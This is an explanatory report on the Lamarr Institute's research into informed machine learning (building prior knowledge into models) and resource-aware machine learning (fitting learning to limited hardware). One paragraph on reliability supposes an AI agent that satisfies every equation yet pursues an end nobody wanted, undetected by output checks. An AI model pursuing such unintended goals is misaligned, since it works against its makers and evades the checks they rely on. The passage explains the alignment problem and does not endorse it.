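# Informed and Resource-Aware Machine Learning at the Lamarr Institute

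## The institute and its two research programmes

The Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence is a German research centre with sites in Dortmund, Bonn and Sankt Augustin, a town just outside Bonn. According to the institute, it consists of TU Dortmund University, the University of Bonn and two institutes of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's large organisation for applied research. Fraunhofer IAIS in Sankt Augustin specialises in intelligent analysis and information systems, and Fraunhofer IML in Dortmund specialises in material flow and logistics. The federal research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia fund the Lamarr Institute permanently. The institute works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, as older software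 did.

Two of the Lamarr Institute's research programmes start from the premise that training examples alone leave things out. In informed machine learning, researchers add prior knowledge, which is validated information about a problem, such as an equation, a rule or a simulation, that exists separately from the training data. In resource-aware machine learning, they design the learning method together with the hardware that will run it, so that it uses less energy, memory, time or communication. The institute holds that this work leads to reliable and interpretable systems, meaning people can understand the model directly.

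### From a four-year project to a permanent institute

The institute began as a project with an end date. In 2018 the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) set up the Competence Center Machine Learning Rhine-Ruhr, ML2R for short. It had the same four partners and two computer scientists at its head, Katharina Morik of TU Dortmund and Stefan Wrobel of the University of Bonn and Fraunhofer IAIS. The plan was for four years at first, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Competence Center Machine Learning Rhine-Ruhr ML2R*, with three research areas. Two of them are recognisably the programmes of today. "Machine Learning with Complex Knowledge" was to bring logical knowledge into learning systems so that results stay reliable even when data are few or uncertain, and "Machine Learning with Restricted Resources" was to make learning work on smartphones and embedded sensors. (The remaining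 area dealt with making automated decisions understandable and traceable for people.)

In November 2020 the federal and state governments agreed to make five such centres permanent through the Joint Science Conference (GWK), where they decide on shared research funding. GWK's *Bund und Länder stärken die Förderung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020) sets out the terms. Each centre first had to pass a scientific evaluation, after which the federal government and the host state would each pay half. The federal half had a yearly ceiling of between €7.5 million and €12.5 million per centre.

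An international panel evaluated the five in 2021, and all of them passed, according to TU Dortmund's *AI Competence Center Receives Permanent Funding*. The start was delayed from 1 January to 1 July 2022, when ML2R became the Lamarr Institute. The name honours Hedy Lamarr, the Austrian-American inventor who did pioneering work on precursors of Bluetooth and WLAN. The institute also wanted the name to underline its commitment to advancing women in computer science and other technical fields.

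The funding is permanent but allocated in budget periods. The two governments set aside around €126 million, initially until 2028, according to TU Dortmund's *Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Inaugurated*. That is roughly €19 to 23 million a year, depending on when in 2028 the period ends, and is consistent with the ceiling from 2020 once the state's matching funds are added to the federal share. The money was to pay for up to eleven new AI professorships at the two universities. Thirty-two professors already working there joined the institute as principal investigators.

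The Lamarr Institute is one of six national AI competence centres. BMBF's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the others as BIFOLD in Berlin, MCML in Munich, ScaDS.AI in Dresden and Leipzig, the Tübingen AI Center, and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), which is the only one of the six funded through project grants. The ministry has since become the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space.

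Four directors run the institute. The founding directors were Morik, Wrobel, Christian Bauckhage of the University of Bonn and Fraunhofer IAIS, and Michael ten Hompel of Fraunhofer IML. Morik retired from her chair at the end of 2022, and Jakob Rehof, a professor of software engineering at TU Dortmund, became a director on 1 April 2024, as the Lamarr Institute announced. In September 2026, Winter (2026) reported in *Alice Kirchheim Appointed to the Board of Directors of the Lamarr Institute* that Kirchheim, the head of Fraunhofer IML, was succeeding ten Hompel. As of December 2026, the Lamarr Institute lists its directors as Rehof for TU Dortmund, Wrobel for the University of Bonn, Bauckhage for Fraunhofer IAIS and Kirchheim for Fraunhofer IML. Morik and ten Hompel are directors emeritus.

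### Where the two lines of work came from

The resource-aware line is the older of the two as an organised effort, and it is largely Morik's. From 2011 to 2022 she led Collaborative Research Center 876 (SFB 876, for *Sonderforschungsbereich*) at TU Dortmund, from which ML2R grew. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded it, and DFG's *SFB 876* lists Morik as the centre's spokesperson. It closed on 31 December 2022 because such centres can run for at most twelve years, according to TU Dortmund's *End of the Collaborative Research Centre SFB876*. By then it comprised 14 projects, and more than 80 researchers had earned doctorates in it, according to TU Dortmund's *Groundbreaking CRC Ends after Twelve Successful Years*.

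The formal title of CRC 876 was "Providing Information by Resource-Constrained Data Analysis". Its *Long-Term Vision* defined a resource constraint as a relation between the demands of analysing the data and the technical capabilities of the device. A phone can run short of memory, but so can a large computing centre if a telescope or particle detector delivers more data than the centre can store. This is why CRC 876 had projects on both small mobile devices and astrophysics, with a further group of projects to connect them.

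CRC 876's *About Us* gives traffic forecasting as an example. A modern car records its speed, acceleration and windscreen wiper state, which are all useful for predicting traffic. If every car sent this data unprocessed to a central database, the cost and the load on mobile networks would be unacceptable. The car therefore has to select and compress the data first, using only its onboard computing power. Another example is a detector that makes viruses visible on video and has to recognise them quickly, preferably on a portable device in the field.

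In the first of three funding periods, each discipline took stock of its own constraints. In the second, the researchers joined machine learning to embedded systems (small computers built into other equipment) and measured how much energy both consumed. In the third, they wanted to state how much a given learning method consumes on given hardware and how good its results will be, so that users could choose among methods. Jian-Jia Chen, who co-headed three of the centre's projects, now chairs the institute's resource-aware area. The area's current topics, according to the Lamarr Institute's *Resource-aware Machine Learning*, include leaner versions of the transformer networks behind language models, "anytime" models that can give an answer even if interrupted, and learning on quantum computers.

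Informed machine learning has no such founding date. Weather forecasters have combined measurements with physical models since the 1950s, and by the late 2010s many groups were doing something similar with neural networks under various names. The institute's umbrella term comes from *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), a survey whose fourteen authors all belonged to the Fraunhofer Center for Machine Learning. Nine of them worked at Fraunhofer IAIS, including Bauckhage and the lead author, Laura von Rueden.

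At ML2R this work became one branch of a wider area, hybrid machine learning, alongside research on data representation and learning theory. The early results ML2R reported included a model of environmental stress on crops, which combined expert knowledge with data-driven methods and won first place in the 2019 Syngenta Crop Challenge, a data science competition. At the institute, informed machine learning still belongs to the hybrid area, where Bauckhage and Ramsés Sánchez are the contacts. In 2025 Schulz and Bauckhage collected practical uses of informed machine learning in the book *Informed Machine Learning*.

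### The four parts of a learning pipeline

Both programmes intervene in the same process, which von Rueden and colleagues divide into training data, hypothesis set, learning algorithm and final hypothesis. An engineer might, for example, want to predict a car's braking distance from its speed.

The training data are her examples, perhaps 200 test stops, each a pair of a speed *v* and a distance *d*. The hypothesis set is all the models that the method can choose from. If she chooses straight lines, the set contains every formula *d* = *av* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are numbers, so the method can't produce a curve however many stops she measures. With a neural network, the architecture (how many layers there are and how they connect) determines the set, and the weights, often millions of them, take the place of *a* and *b*.

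The learning algorithm is the procedure that searches this set. Typically it looks for the model *h* with the smallest average squared error on the examples,

(1/*n*) Σ (*h*(*v*ᵢ) − *d*ᵢ)²,

where *n* is the number of stops and *v*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ are the speed and distance in stop *i*. The final hypothesis is the one model on which the search ends, with its numbers now fixed. It is what people usually mean by "the trained model", and it may be the only part that ever gets into the car.

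Suppose the engineer remembers from mechanics that the distance grows with the square of the speed if the brakes slow the car at a constant rate. She can use this at any of the four points. She can simulate stops at speeds that nobody tested and add them to the data. She can replace the straight lines with curves of the form *d* = *av*². She can add a penalty to the error whenever a candidate model predicts a shorter distance at a higher speed (a knowledge-based loss term). Or she can leave the training unchanged and check the finished model against the formula.

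Von Rueden and colleagues reserve the word "informed" for machine learning in which the knowledge exists beforehand, separately from the data, and someone builds it in explicitly. Engineers have always put know-how into machine learning, if only by deciding what to measure, but this know-how is hard to identify once it is part of the system's design.

The limits of a device affect the same four parts. A sensor with little memory may have to discard data as they arrive. A small chip can only run small models, which shrinks the hypothesis set. A battery limits how long the search can run. The final hypothesis has to predict before the car needs to brake.

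### Triangular AI and what the institute promises

The institute calls its overall goal Triangular AI, or AI³. The Lamarr Institute's *Research on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* bases this goal on the history of AI. Early AI relied on rules written by experts, so it had knowledge but did not learn. The present generation learns from very large amounts of data but, in the institute's view, tends to lack knowledge and context. A third generation should combine data, knowledge and context, with general intelligence as the long-term goal.

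Informed machine learning supplies the knowledge corner of this triangle. Resource-aware learning fits under context, which for the institute includes the available hardware and other resources, a system's access to the world, and its interactions with people. In the Lamarr Institute's *Hybrid Machine Learning*, "context" refers to the reward signals that some algorithms learn from. The term is broad enough to cover both a chip's memory and a reward signal, so Triangular AI is probably best read as a research agenda rather than a method that could be run.

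The institute expects hybrid machine learning to produce solutions that are efficient, robust, explainable and trustworthy. Von Rueden makes the case for informed machine learning in the institute's *Informed Machine Learning*, an introduction for general readers. She argues that data can reveal patterns nobody knew about, while prior knowledge contributes statements people have already validated. A model that uses both should need fewer examples, and its developers can check it against the prior knowledge. In her example of self-driving cars, simulated traffic scenes supplement recorded ones during training and can also be used to validate the finished model. She expects both uses to make driving safer. Bauckhage, Schulz and von Rueden are more cautious in the opening chapter of the 2025 book, where they write that prior knowledge "can help" to improve trustworthiness and generalisation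 (how well a model does on cases it was not trained on), and to ensure that a model conforms to regulations or safety demands.

Strictly, an explainable model needs a separate method to account for its outputs, whereas people can understand an interpretable model as it stands. The institute's predecessor, ML2R, did not distinguish between the two. Its *Trustworthy Machine Learning* described explainability as making operating principles and results interpretable for human experts.

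The institute promises that its resource-aware programme will deliver sustainable, environmentally friendly learning that works even on devices with little computing power, energy or memory. Morik said at the inauguration that this focus distinguishes the Lamarr Institute. Statements differ on how much accuracy is lost to the savings. ML2R advertised methods that work quickly and efficiently "without compromising on the quality of the results". SFB 876 had been more guarded, saying that researchers would, depending on the problem, have to trade accuracy against consumption. The institute's current description of anytime models also allows for performance that declines gracefully when resources are tight.

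### Reliability in the engineering sense

All of these promises concern reliability in the engineering sense, meaning that a system gives correct results, copes with disturbances and stays within known constraints. The ML2R researchers used "AI safety" to mean testing and evaluating the whole process, from the choice of training data to practical use, with autonomous driving as a leading case.

In much of the current debate about AI, "safety" instead refers to whether an advanced AI pursues the goals that its makers intended. Researchers call this the alignment problem. The braking model can't have this problem because it has no goals; it can only be wrong about distances. But an AI agent that makes and carries out plans could get all the physics right, run on a tiny chip, and still work towards an end that nobody wanted. Checking its outputs against equations might not expose this, since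 a harmful plan need not violate any equation. Explicit rules can forbid only the harmful conduct that somebody thought of in advance.

The institute also uses the phrase "responsible AI", which refers to a different subject. *German AI Centers Jointly Train Researchers in Responsible AI* (Winter, 2026) describes a course that the six centres completed in November 2026. More than 40 doctoral candidates and researchers received certificates. The course covered who bears responsibility for AI systems and how to make them technically, legally and ethically accountable. The philosopher Eva Schmidt of TU Dortmund opened it with a keynote on keeping a human in final control, who is liable for past errors and who has to prevent future ones. The people who build and use a system have these duties even if the system has no goals.

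## Ways of building prior knowledge into a learning system

"Informed machine learning" covers a wide variety of methods, and von Rueden and colleagues tightened its definition over successive versions of their survey. The final version, from 2021, also requires the prior knowledge to have a formal representation, such as an equation or a logic rule. A foreman's hunch that a machine sounds wrong doesn't count until someone has expressed it in a form a computer can process.

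They sort the methods by where the knowledge comes from, what form it takes, and where it enters the learning pipeline. The source can be science, the expertise of a particular group, or "world knowledge", meaning everyday facts that almost everyone knows. World knowledge also includes linguistics, which an earlier version placed under a fourth source, the social sciences. Knowledge can enter at any of the four parts of the pipeline from the braking example. The table shows the eight forms with a typical route for each.

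| Form of the knowledge | Example | Typical source | Typical point of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic equations | Water in a lake does not get lighter with depth | Science | Learning algorithm |
| Differential equations | The heat equation | Science | Learning algorithm |
| Simulation results | The computed flow of a fluid | Science | Training data |
| Spatial invariances | A rotated object is still the same object | World | Hypothesis set |
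| Logic rules | An animal that flies and lays eggs is a bird | World | Hypothesis set |
| Knowledge graphs | "Man wears shirt" | World | Hypothesis set |
| Probabilistic relations | A driver's age correlates with risk aversion | Experts | Hypothesis set |
| Human feedback | A person prefers one behaviour to another | Experts | Learning algorithm |

Most of the researchers in the reviewed papers wanted better performance. Interpretability was only a minor goal, which is relevant to the institute's claim that such methods lead to interpretable systems.

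### One method for each point of entry

Simulation is a common way to put knowledge into the training data. Engineers predicting how a composite textile drapes over a mould can simulate extra training cases, because real experiments are expensive. Researchers working on lake temperatures instead gave the network the simulated temperature as an additional input. The network then mostly has to learn where the simulation is wrong, which is easier than learning the lake's physics from scratch. The main difficulty, according to von Rueden and colleagues, is the mismatch between simulated and real data.

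A knowledge-based artificial neural network (KBANN), a technique from the 1990s, builds rules into the hypothesis set. Suppose a factory has two rules: an alarm sounds if a machine is overheating and nobody is testing it, and a machine counts as overheating if its temperature is high and its fan is off. The designer gives each statement a neuron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs and switches on above a threshold. Required conditions get positive weights and forbidden ones get negative weights. If "temperature high" and "fan off" each have a weight of 4 and the threshold is 6, the overheating neuron switches on only when both hold, because their weights add up to 8. The alarm neuron could have a weight of 4 from "overheating", −4 from "under test" and a threshold of 2.

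The designer then adds neurons that the rules don't mention, shifts all the weights slightly, and trains the network on data as usual. The rules set only the starting point, so training can correct a bad rule but can also weaken a good one. Von Rueden and colleagues wonder whether the technique is still feasible for deep networks, since it was developed when networks had only a few layers.

In the learning algorithm, the usual method is a knowledge-based loss term. Training looks for the model *f* that minimises

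λₗ Σᵢ L(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) + λᵣ R(*f*) + λₖ Lₖ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *x*ᵢ).

The first term is the ordinary error on the examples, where *x*ᵢ is an input and *y*ᵢ its correct answer, or label. R is a regularisation term, which discourages needlessly complicated models. Lₖ measures how badly the model's outputs violate the prior knowledge, and the three λs are weights the developer chooses. Lₖ doesn't contain *y*ᵢ, so the developer can apply it to unlabelled inputs.

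For example, a network that models a lake might be given the rule that water must not get less dense with depth. If its predictions imply a density of 999.9 kg/m³ at 2 metres and 999.6 kg/m³ at 5 metres, they violate the rule by 0.3 kg/m³. With a λₖ of 2, this adds 0.6 to the loss. If the two values were swapped, the penalty would be zero. The rule is only a soft constraint, so training will leave the violation in place if that reduces the other loss terms by more than 0.6. The weights are known to be hard to choose, because a small λₖ gives the rule little effect and a large one can make the network fit the measurements poorly.

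Finally, developers can check the final hypothesis against prior knowledge after training. They would run the finished lake model, compute the same 0.3, and discard the prediction or mark it as suspicious, but the check wouldn't supply a better prediction. They can also use the average violation to compare models that are equally accurate. Researchers at Fraunhofer IAIS have checked models for self-driving cars against street maps in this way.

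### Does the definition still separate anything?

The taxonomy is so broad that much of ordinary machine learning qualifies as informed. Under human feedback, von Rueden and colleagues include reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) in which people compare sequences of actions and the system learns a reward function from their preferences. They also give the convolutional network, the standard architecture for images, as an example of knowledge in the hypothesis set, because its design is based on the assumption that an object remains the same object wherever it appears in the picture.

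The survey excludes labelling data, engineering features and standard active learning, in which an algorithm asks a person to label the most useful examples. This boundary is hard to defend, because marking a picture as a cat and marking one robot's movement as better than another's both turn a person's judgement into a training signal. The survey also notes that people can give such feedback without explaining their decision, which fits poorly with a definition that requires formal knowledge.

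The definition does usefully identify a narrower group of methods, in which someone can write the knowledge down separately and test the model against it. This group includes methods that use the lake rule, but not those that use a thousand unexplained preferences. The institute's case for reliability depends mainly on this group, since nobody can check whether a model conforms to unstated knowledge.

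### Pre-training on templates

Loss terms and special architectures take time to design for each application. Von Rueden, Houben and colleagues (2022) proposed a simpler method in *Informed Pre-Training on Prior Knowledge*. They turned the knowledge into a few clean examples, called knowledge prototypes, and had the network memorise these before training it on real data. For German traffic signs, they used the official symbol for each of 43 classes, then trained the network on photographs, repeating each experiment ten times. They also tried 100 slightly rotated, shifted or rescaled versions of each symbol, and compared both approaches with pre-training on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs.

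| Real training images | No pre-training | One symbol per class | 100 versions per class | ImageNet | ImageNet, then 100 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 16.6% | 19.9% | 24.5% | 28.5% | 41.7% |
| 592 | 65.0% | 69.8% | 76.0% | 76.3% | 85.5% |
| 4,710 | 59.0% | 62.2% | 67.9% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| 37,890 | 94.8% | 95.1% | 95.5% | 96.9% | 97.3% |

(Accuracy drops between 592 and 4,710 images because the larger set consists of series of 30 pictures of the same scene, and so contains fewer different scenes.)

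The reported gain of up to 11 percentage points comes from the 100 versions. A single symbol per class gave 3 to 5 points on the smaller sets. With all the photographs, the gain from the 100 versions shrinks to 0.7 points, hardly more than the variation between repeats. So the method mostly makes up for missing data, as intended.

They also trained networks on one collection of handwritten digits and tested them on another, to measure out-of-distribution robustness (performance on data that differ systematically from the training data). With 50 real training images, pre-training on 100 versions of each template raised accuracy from 41.7% to 56.0%. But pre-training on the same number of ordinary digit images, varied in the same way, gave 47.7%, so only about 8 of the 14 points are specific to the templates. On traffic signs, pre-training on varied ordinary photographs didn't help with 592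 images, which is better evidence that the symbols themselves matter.

The last column shows that ImageNet mainly improved the network's early layers, which detect edges and textures, while the symbols mainly improved the later ones, which represent whole concepts. This would explain why the two work better together than alone. The traffic sign network was AlexNet, a 2012 architecture, and it is unclear whether much larger general models would gain as much.

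### When does knowledge help?

In *How Does Knowledge Injection Help in Informed Machine Learning?* (2023), von Rueden, Garcke and Bauckhage tried to find a general way to tell in advance whether a piece of knowledge is worth adding. The Lamarr Institute funded the work.

They proposed measuring accuracy on familiar data, out-of-distribution robustness, and knowledge conformity, which is how well the outputs agree with the prior knowledge. Each depends on the amount of training data, so they defined a summary score, the area under the curve of performance *p* against data size *n*:

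PD = ∫ *p*(*n*) d*n*, taken from the smallest to the largest data size.

Dividing by the largest possible area gives a number between 0 and 1. If the informed model is 10 percentage points more accurate at every size, its score is 0.1 higher. They also recommended reporting the performance at the smallest and largest sizes, and the amount of data a model needs to reach a set level of performance. Their catalogue also includes interpretability, but they did not measure it because there is no agreed way to quantify it.

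Their theory treats prior knowledge as a function in the same space as the data, so the rule behind the training data, the prior knowledge, and the rule behind the unfamiliar test data can be pictured as three points. They conjectured that knowledge helps more on familiar data the closer it lies to the training data, and that it helps most on unfamiliar data when it lies close to the test data and the training data lie far away.

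To test this, they drew three clusters of 96 points each on a plane, one per class. They used tighter clusters to represent the knowledge and another set of clusters to represent the unfamiliar data. They then moved the knowledge and the unfamiliar data sideways over 15 positions, in steps of 0.25, and trained small networks on six amounts of data between 10 and 300 points, ten times per setting. The networks learned either from knowledge and data together or from the knowledge first. Both methods gave the predicted pattern, with large gains in robustness where the knowledge lay near the unfamiliar data.

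This is weaker support than it looks. The derivation splits each model's error into parts and subtracts one model's error from the other's. This leaves a term C plus the difference between the error of the knowledge and the error of the true rule. Von Rueden and colleagues then replace this difference with a distance, which is the key step, but they don't prove that they can. C also contains errors that depend on the amount of data, so it can vary between settings. The derivation also concerns a model that learns from knowledge alone, whereas the networks in the experiment learned from both knowledge and data.

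The experiment has a more basic problem. Its "knowledge" consisted of labelled points. Placing them near the unfamiliar test points means training on examples that resemble the test, so a gain is very likely whether or not the points count as knowledge. The comparison networks never saw these extra points. A better comparison would have given them as many ordinary examples from the same region, much as the traffic sign study did with its varied photographs. In practice, nobody can also measure how far a rule lies from data that haven't arrived yet. The idea remains plausible for physical laws, which hold in conditions that nobody has sampled, but the toy problem doesn't show it.

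### Wrong knowledge and failed training

The knowledge built into a system may be wrong. The survey's rule that animals that fly and lay eggs are birds fails for butterflies. A loss term based on this rule would penalise a model for classifying butterflies correctly, and the penalty would grow with the weight the developer gave the term. Von Rueden and colleagues partly address this problem in the pre-training paper, where they write that knowledge can change over time and that a model that learns the knowledge first and the data afterwards can still adapt. They are right, but the data can also override a true rule, so pre-training can't guarantee that the finished model obeys a safety rule.

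Correct knowledge can fail as well. A physics-informed neural network has a loss term that measures how far its output is from satisfying a differential equation at selected points. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tried this on the convection equation,

∂*u*/∂*t* + β ∂*u*/∂*x* = 0,

which describes a shape *u* that travels sideways at speed β without changing. The starting shape was a simple sine wave, and an exact solution exists. The networks did well at low speeds, but for β above 10 the error reached almost 100%. On an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, one network had an error of 93%.

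The networks were large enough to represent the right answer. Krishnapriyan and colleagues attributed the errors to the physics term, which made the loss much harder to minimise. Reducing its weight made training easier, but the solutions no longer satisfied the equation. Two changes to training cut the error by up to one or two orders of magnitude: starting with a low speed and raising it gradually, and learning one stretch of time after another instead of the whole period at once.

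Researchers still disagree about the cause. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, attributed the failures to rounding. With the usual 32-bit numbers, the training algorithm stops early because it can no longer detect small improvements. When they continued training a failed network with 64-bit numbers, the error fell steeply. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, found that 64-bit training on a wave equation worked with a grid of 10,201 points but failed with 144. The network satisfied the equation at those 144 points but violated it in between. When they also penalised abrupt changes in the violation from place to place, training succeeded even on the small grid.

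*Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (He and Yuan, 2026) tested the 64-bit remedy on convection at β = 50, counting an error below 5% as success. One of five runs succeeded, up from none, and three others had errors between 5% and 8%. A different remedy, which adds a penalty when overlapping predictions disagree, succeeded in two runs with 32-bit numbers and three with 64-bit numbers.

In these hard cases, the network was given the equation and the conditions at the edges but no measurements from inside the region, which might have exposed or prevented the error. The failures still matter for reliability because a low knowledge-based loss shows only that the model satisfies the law at the points checked during training. Developers need to test it at other points too.

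### The argument from scale

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a broader objection in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision made early progress by building in human knowledge, but that general methods that exploited growing computing power eventually performed better. If he is right, informed machine learning is at best a temporary solution.

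In the opening chapter of the 2025 book, Bauckhage and colleagues in effect reply to Sutton, though they don't mention him. They write that hardly any organisation outside the IT sector has the enormous data sets behind today's general models, and that not everyone can adapt such a model to their own needs. They also see signs of diminishing returns from training ever larger models on ever more data, citing a preprint that first appeared in 2020.

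The remark about diminishing returns now looks like a poor reason to expect general models to stall. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score has kept rising. Returns could still be diminishing while developers spend more, because the index measures what the best models can do and not what each improvement costs. But a company deciding whether to wait for a better general model will care mostly about what that model can do.

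The point about scarce data holds up better, with a qualification. A company no longer needs a huge data set of its own to benefit from a general model, because it can use one that somebody else has trained. But it can't get measurements that nobody has made this way. A good example from the book is the long-term fatigue strength of metals, which is expensive to measure. The book's contributors combined expert knowledge with old and new test data, and matched the precision of the standard procedure at considerably lower cost. Sutton's examples come from fields where data or computing power kept growing, but computing power alone isn't enough to determine when a new alloy will break.

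Some recent work at the Lamarr Institute combines prior knowledge with the general approach of training one model on a large amount of data. *Foundation Inference Models for Markov Jump Processes* (Berghaus, Cvejoski and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that switch at random between a limited number of states, such as a channel in a cell membrane that opens and closes. To infer the switching rates from sparse and noisy observations, scientists would normally train a new model for each data set. Berghaus and colleagues instead simulated a wide range of such systems, with different rates, observation times and kinds of noise, and trained a single network to recover the rates. Without further training, the network estimated rates for real ion channel recordings, molecular simulations and simple models of protein folding about as well as leading methods trained on each data set. All the prior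 knowledge is in the simulator, so somebody has to know which systems to simulate, and the network could still fail on a process very different from all of them.

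## Fitting machine learning to limited energy, memory and time

The Dortmund researchers behind resource-aware machine learning hold that making a learning system efficient requires a suitable combination of software and hardware improvements. Morik and Chen (2023) argue this in *Introduction*, the first chapter of a book on CRC 876's results. Their best evidence comes from decision trees.

A decision tree classifies an item through a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a temperature is above 60 °C. Each answer leads to another question until the chain ends in a label. A programmer can store the questions as data and write a short loop that looks them up, or unfold the whole tree into a long program of nested if-else statements. Morik and Chen give figures for both versions on an ARM processor, a type common in phones, and on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose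 circuits engineers can rewire for a particular task. The trees had 1,349 nodes on average. (The speeds in the table come from dividing power by energy.)

| Version and chip | Power | Energy per item | Items per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tree, FPGA | 0.008 W | 6.84 nJ | 1.2 million |
| Unfolded tree, FPGA | 0.068 W | 45.95 nJ | 1.5 million |
| Plain tree, ARM | 1.53 W | 105.5 nJ | 14.5 million |
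| Unfolded tree, ARM | 1.53 W | 52.76 nJ | 29 million |

Unfolding the tree halves its energy use on the ARM processor, because the program runs twice as fast at the same power. On the FPGA, unfolding multiplies energy use by almost seven. Speed rises by only about a quarter while power rises more than eightfold, presumably because the unfolded tree takes up far more circuitry. The plain tree uses 94% less energy on the FPGA than on the ARM processor, but the unfolded tree uses only 13% less.

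The FPGA is also much slower. To classify ten million items a second, it would have to run about nine copies of the plain tree in parallel, assuming they fit.

### Doing without floating-point numbers

Part of the energy goes into arithmetic. On the Lamarr Institute's website, Sebastian Buschjäger, who coordinates its resource-aware research, lists figures for an older generation of chips. Adding two 32-bit integers takes 0.1 picojoules, and adding two floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions, takes 0.9. Multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules for integers and 3.7 for floating-point numbers, so switching to integers saves little unless the algorithm also replaces multiplications with additions. Some very small processors have no floating-point circuits and have to emulate them in software, which is slow.

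Integer Markov random fields, one of CRC 876's main technical results, use no floating-point numbers. A Markov random field gives the probability of every combination of states that a set of variables can take. Morik's example in *Machine Learning under Resource Constraints* is a phone, with variables for whether the torch is on, the map is open and it is raining. A graph links the variables that depend directly on each other. The model has a parameter θ for each state of each variable and for each pair of states of two linked variables. The score *s*(*x*) of a combination *x* is the sum of the parameters that apply to it.

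An ordinary Markov random field turns scores into probabilities with the exponential function. In 2014 Piatkowski, Lee and Morik, in *The Integer Approximation of Undirected Graphical Models*, replaced it with powers of two,

*p*(*x*) = 2^*s*(*x*) / Σ_*y* 2^*s*(*y*),

where the sum runs over all combinations *y* and every θ is a whole number between 0 and a limit *K*. The new base does no harm in itself, because an ordinary model gives the same probabilities if its parameters are ln 2 times as large. Accuracy suffers because the parameters have to be whole numbers. In return, a processor can compute a power of two by shifting a binary digit to the left.

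Suppose the torch was off in 80 of 100 observations and on in 20. The ideal parameters would be the base-2 logarithms of these frequencies. Piatkowski and colleagues approximate the logarithm of a count by its bit length, the number of digits it has in binary. The bit length is 7 for 80, 5 for 20 and 7 for the total of 100. Subtracting the total's bit length from the others gives 0 for "off" and −2 for "on". Negative parameters aren't allowed, so the algorithm adds 2 to both, which changes no probability. The model then gives "off" a probability of

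2² / (2² + 2⁰) = 4/5 = 80%,

which is exactly right. But 70 and 30 also have bit lengths of 7 and 5, so a torch that was off 70% of the time would get the same 80%. For a single two-state variable the model can't express anything between 67% and 80%.

With many linked variables, adding up all the combinations takes too long. The standard shortcut, belief propagation, passes messages between neighbouring variables in the graph. Each message contains a number for every state of the receiving variable, and the algorithm computes these numbers by multiplying incoming messages and summing over the sending variable's states. The numbers soon exceed 65,535, the largest that fits into 16 bits. A floating-point program would divide each message by its total to keep the numbers small, but integer division would turn the resulting fractions into zeros.

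Piatkowski and colleagues therefore keep only the approximate bit length β of each message. For a message from variable *v* to its neighbour *u*,

β_*vu*(*y*) = max_*x* [θ_*vu*(*x*, *y*) + θ_*v*(*x*) + Σ_*w* β_*wv*(*x*)],

where *x* is a state of *v*, *y* is a state of *u*, and *w* runs over the other neighbours of *v*. Multiplication becomes addition, and the sum over states becomes its largest term. If the exact message from "rain" to "torch" is 2⁵ + 2³ = 40 for "on" and 2⁴ + 2⁴ = 32 for "off", bit-length propagation keeps 5 and 4. With nothing else to favour either state, the probability of "on" comes out as 67% instead of 56%. The possible error grows with the number of states and neighbours. A user who wants only the single most likely combination loses nothing at this step, because on a tree-shaped graph the largest terms are all the search needs.

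Some models' parameters can't be found directly by counting, so gradient descent adjusts them step by step. The gradient measures the mismatch between how often a state occurs in the data and how often the current model predicts it, and multiplying out the denominators keeps this mismatch in whole numbers. A step can't be smaller than 1, and changing every parameter by 1 would make most of them worse, so for each group of linked variables the algorithm changes only the parameter with the largest mismatch. Morik and Chen describe a later version, integer gradient descent, which guarantees that every intermediate result is an integer.

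The integer model loses more accuracy on some tasks than on others. On artificial data, the ordinary model was right almost every time, while the integer model got worse as the graphs grew. This comparison favours the ordinary model because a floating-point program generated the correct answers. When the models had to divide newspaper sentences into phrases of 22 types, the integer model scored on average less than 1% below the ordinary one. For verb phrases the gap was more than 5%, and with *K* = 2 the results were poor throughout.

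The integer models ran 2.34 times as fast on a desktop processor and 2.56 times as fast on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Morik reports a speed-up of well over ten times for ultra-low-power chips without floating-point circuits. The parameters took about a twentieth of the memory that 64-bit numbers needed, which would be about a tenth of what 32-bit numbers need. In a journal version, *Integer undirected graphical models for resource-constrained systems*, Piatkowski, Lee and Morik (2016) warn that some cases lead to large errors, although their tests on real data showed none, so a user would have to test the method on the task at hand.

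Others have since applied the idea to neural networks. *Tin-Tin* (2025) presents a way to train them with integers on microcontrollers that have at most 144 kilobytes of working memory.

### Rearranging and shrinking forests

Accessing memory often takes more energy than arithmetic. In Buschjäger's list, fetching data from main memory takes 320 to 640 picojoules, thousands of times as much as adding two integers. Fetching it from the cache, a small, fast memory next to the processor, takes 5 to 50 picojoules. A program therefore uses less energy when the data it needs is already in the cache.

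A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, can easily be too large for the cache. But each prediction follows only one path through each tree, and some paths are much more common than others. In *Realization of Random Forest for Real-Time Evaluation through Tree Framing*, Buschjäger, Chen and colleagues (2018) estimate the probability of each branch and multiply these along a path to get the path's probability. If 90% of items go left at the first question and 80% of those go left again, 72% take that path. The programmer can then store the nodes of a common path next to each other, so that they tend to be loaded into the cache together.

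In *Efficient Realization of Decision Trees*, Chen, Su and colleagues cut execution time by up to 75% on servers and up to 70% on embedded systems with a layout that exploits the more common paths through a tree. The trees and their predictions stay the same. The layout helps little if every question splits the items evenly, because then no path is more common than another.

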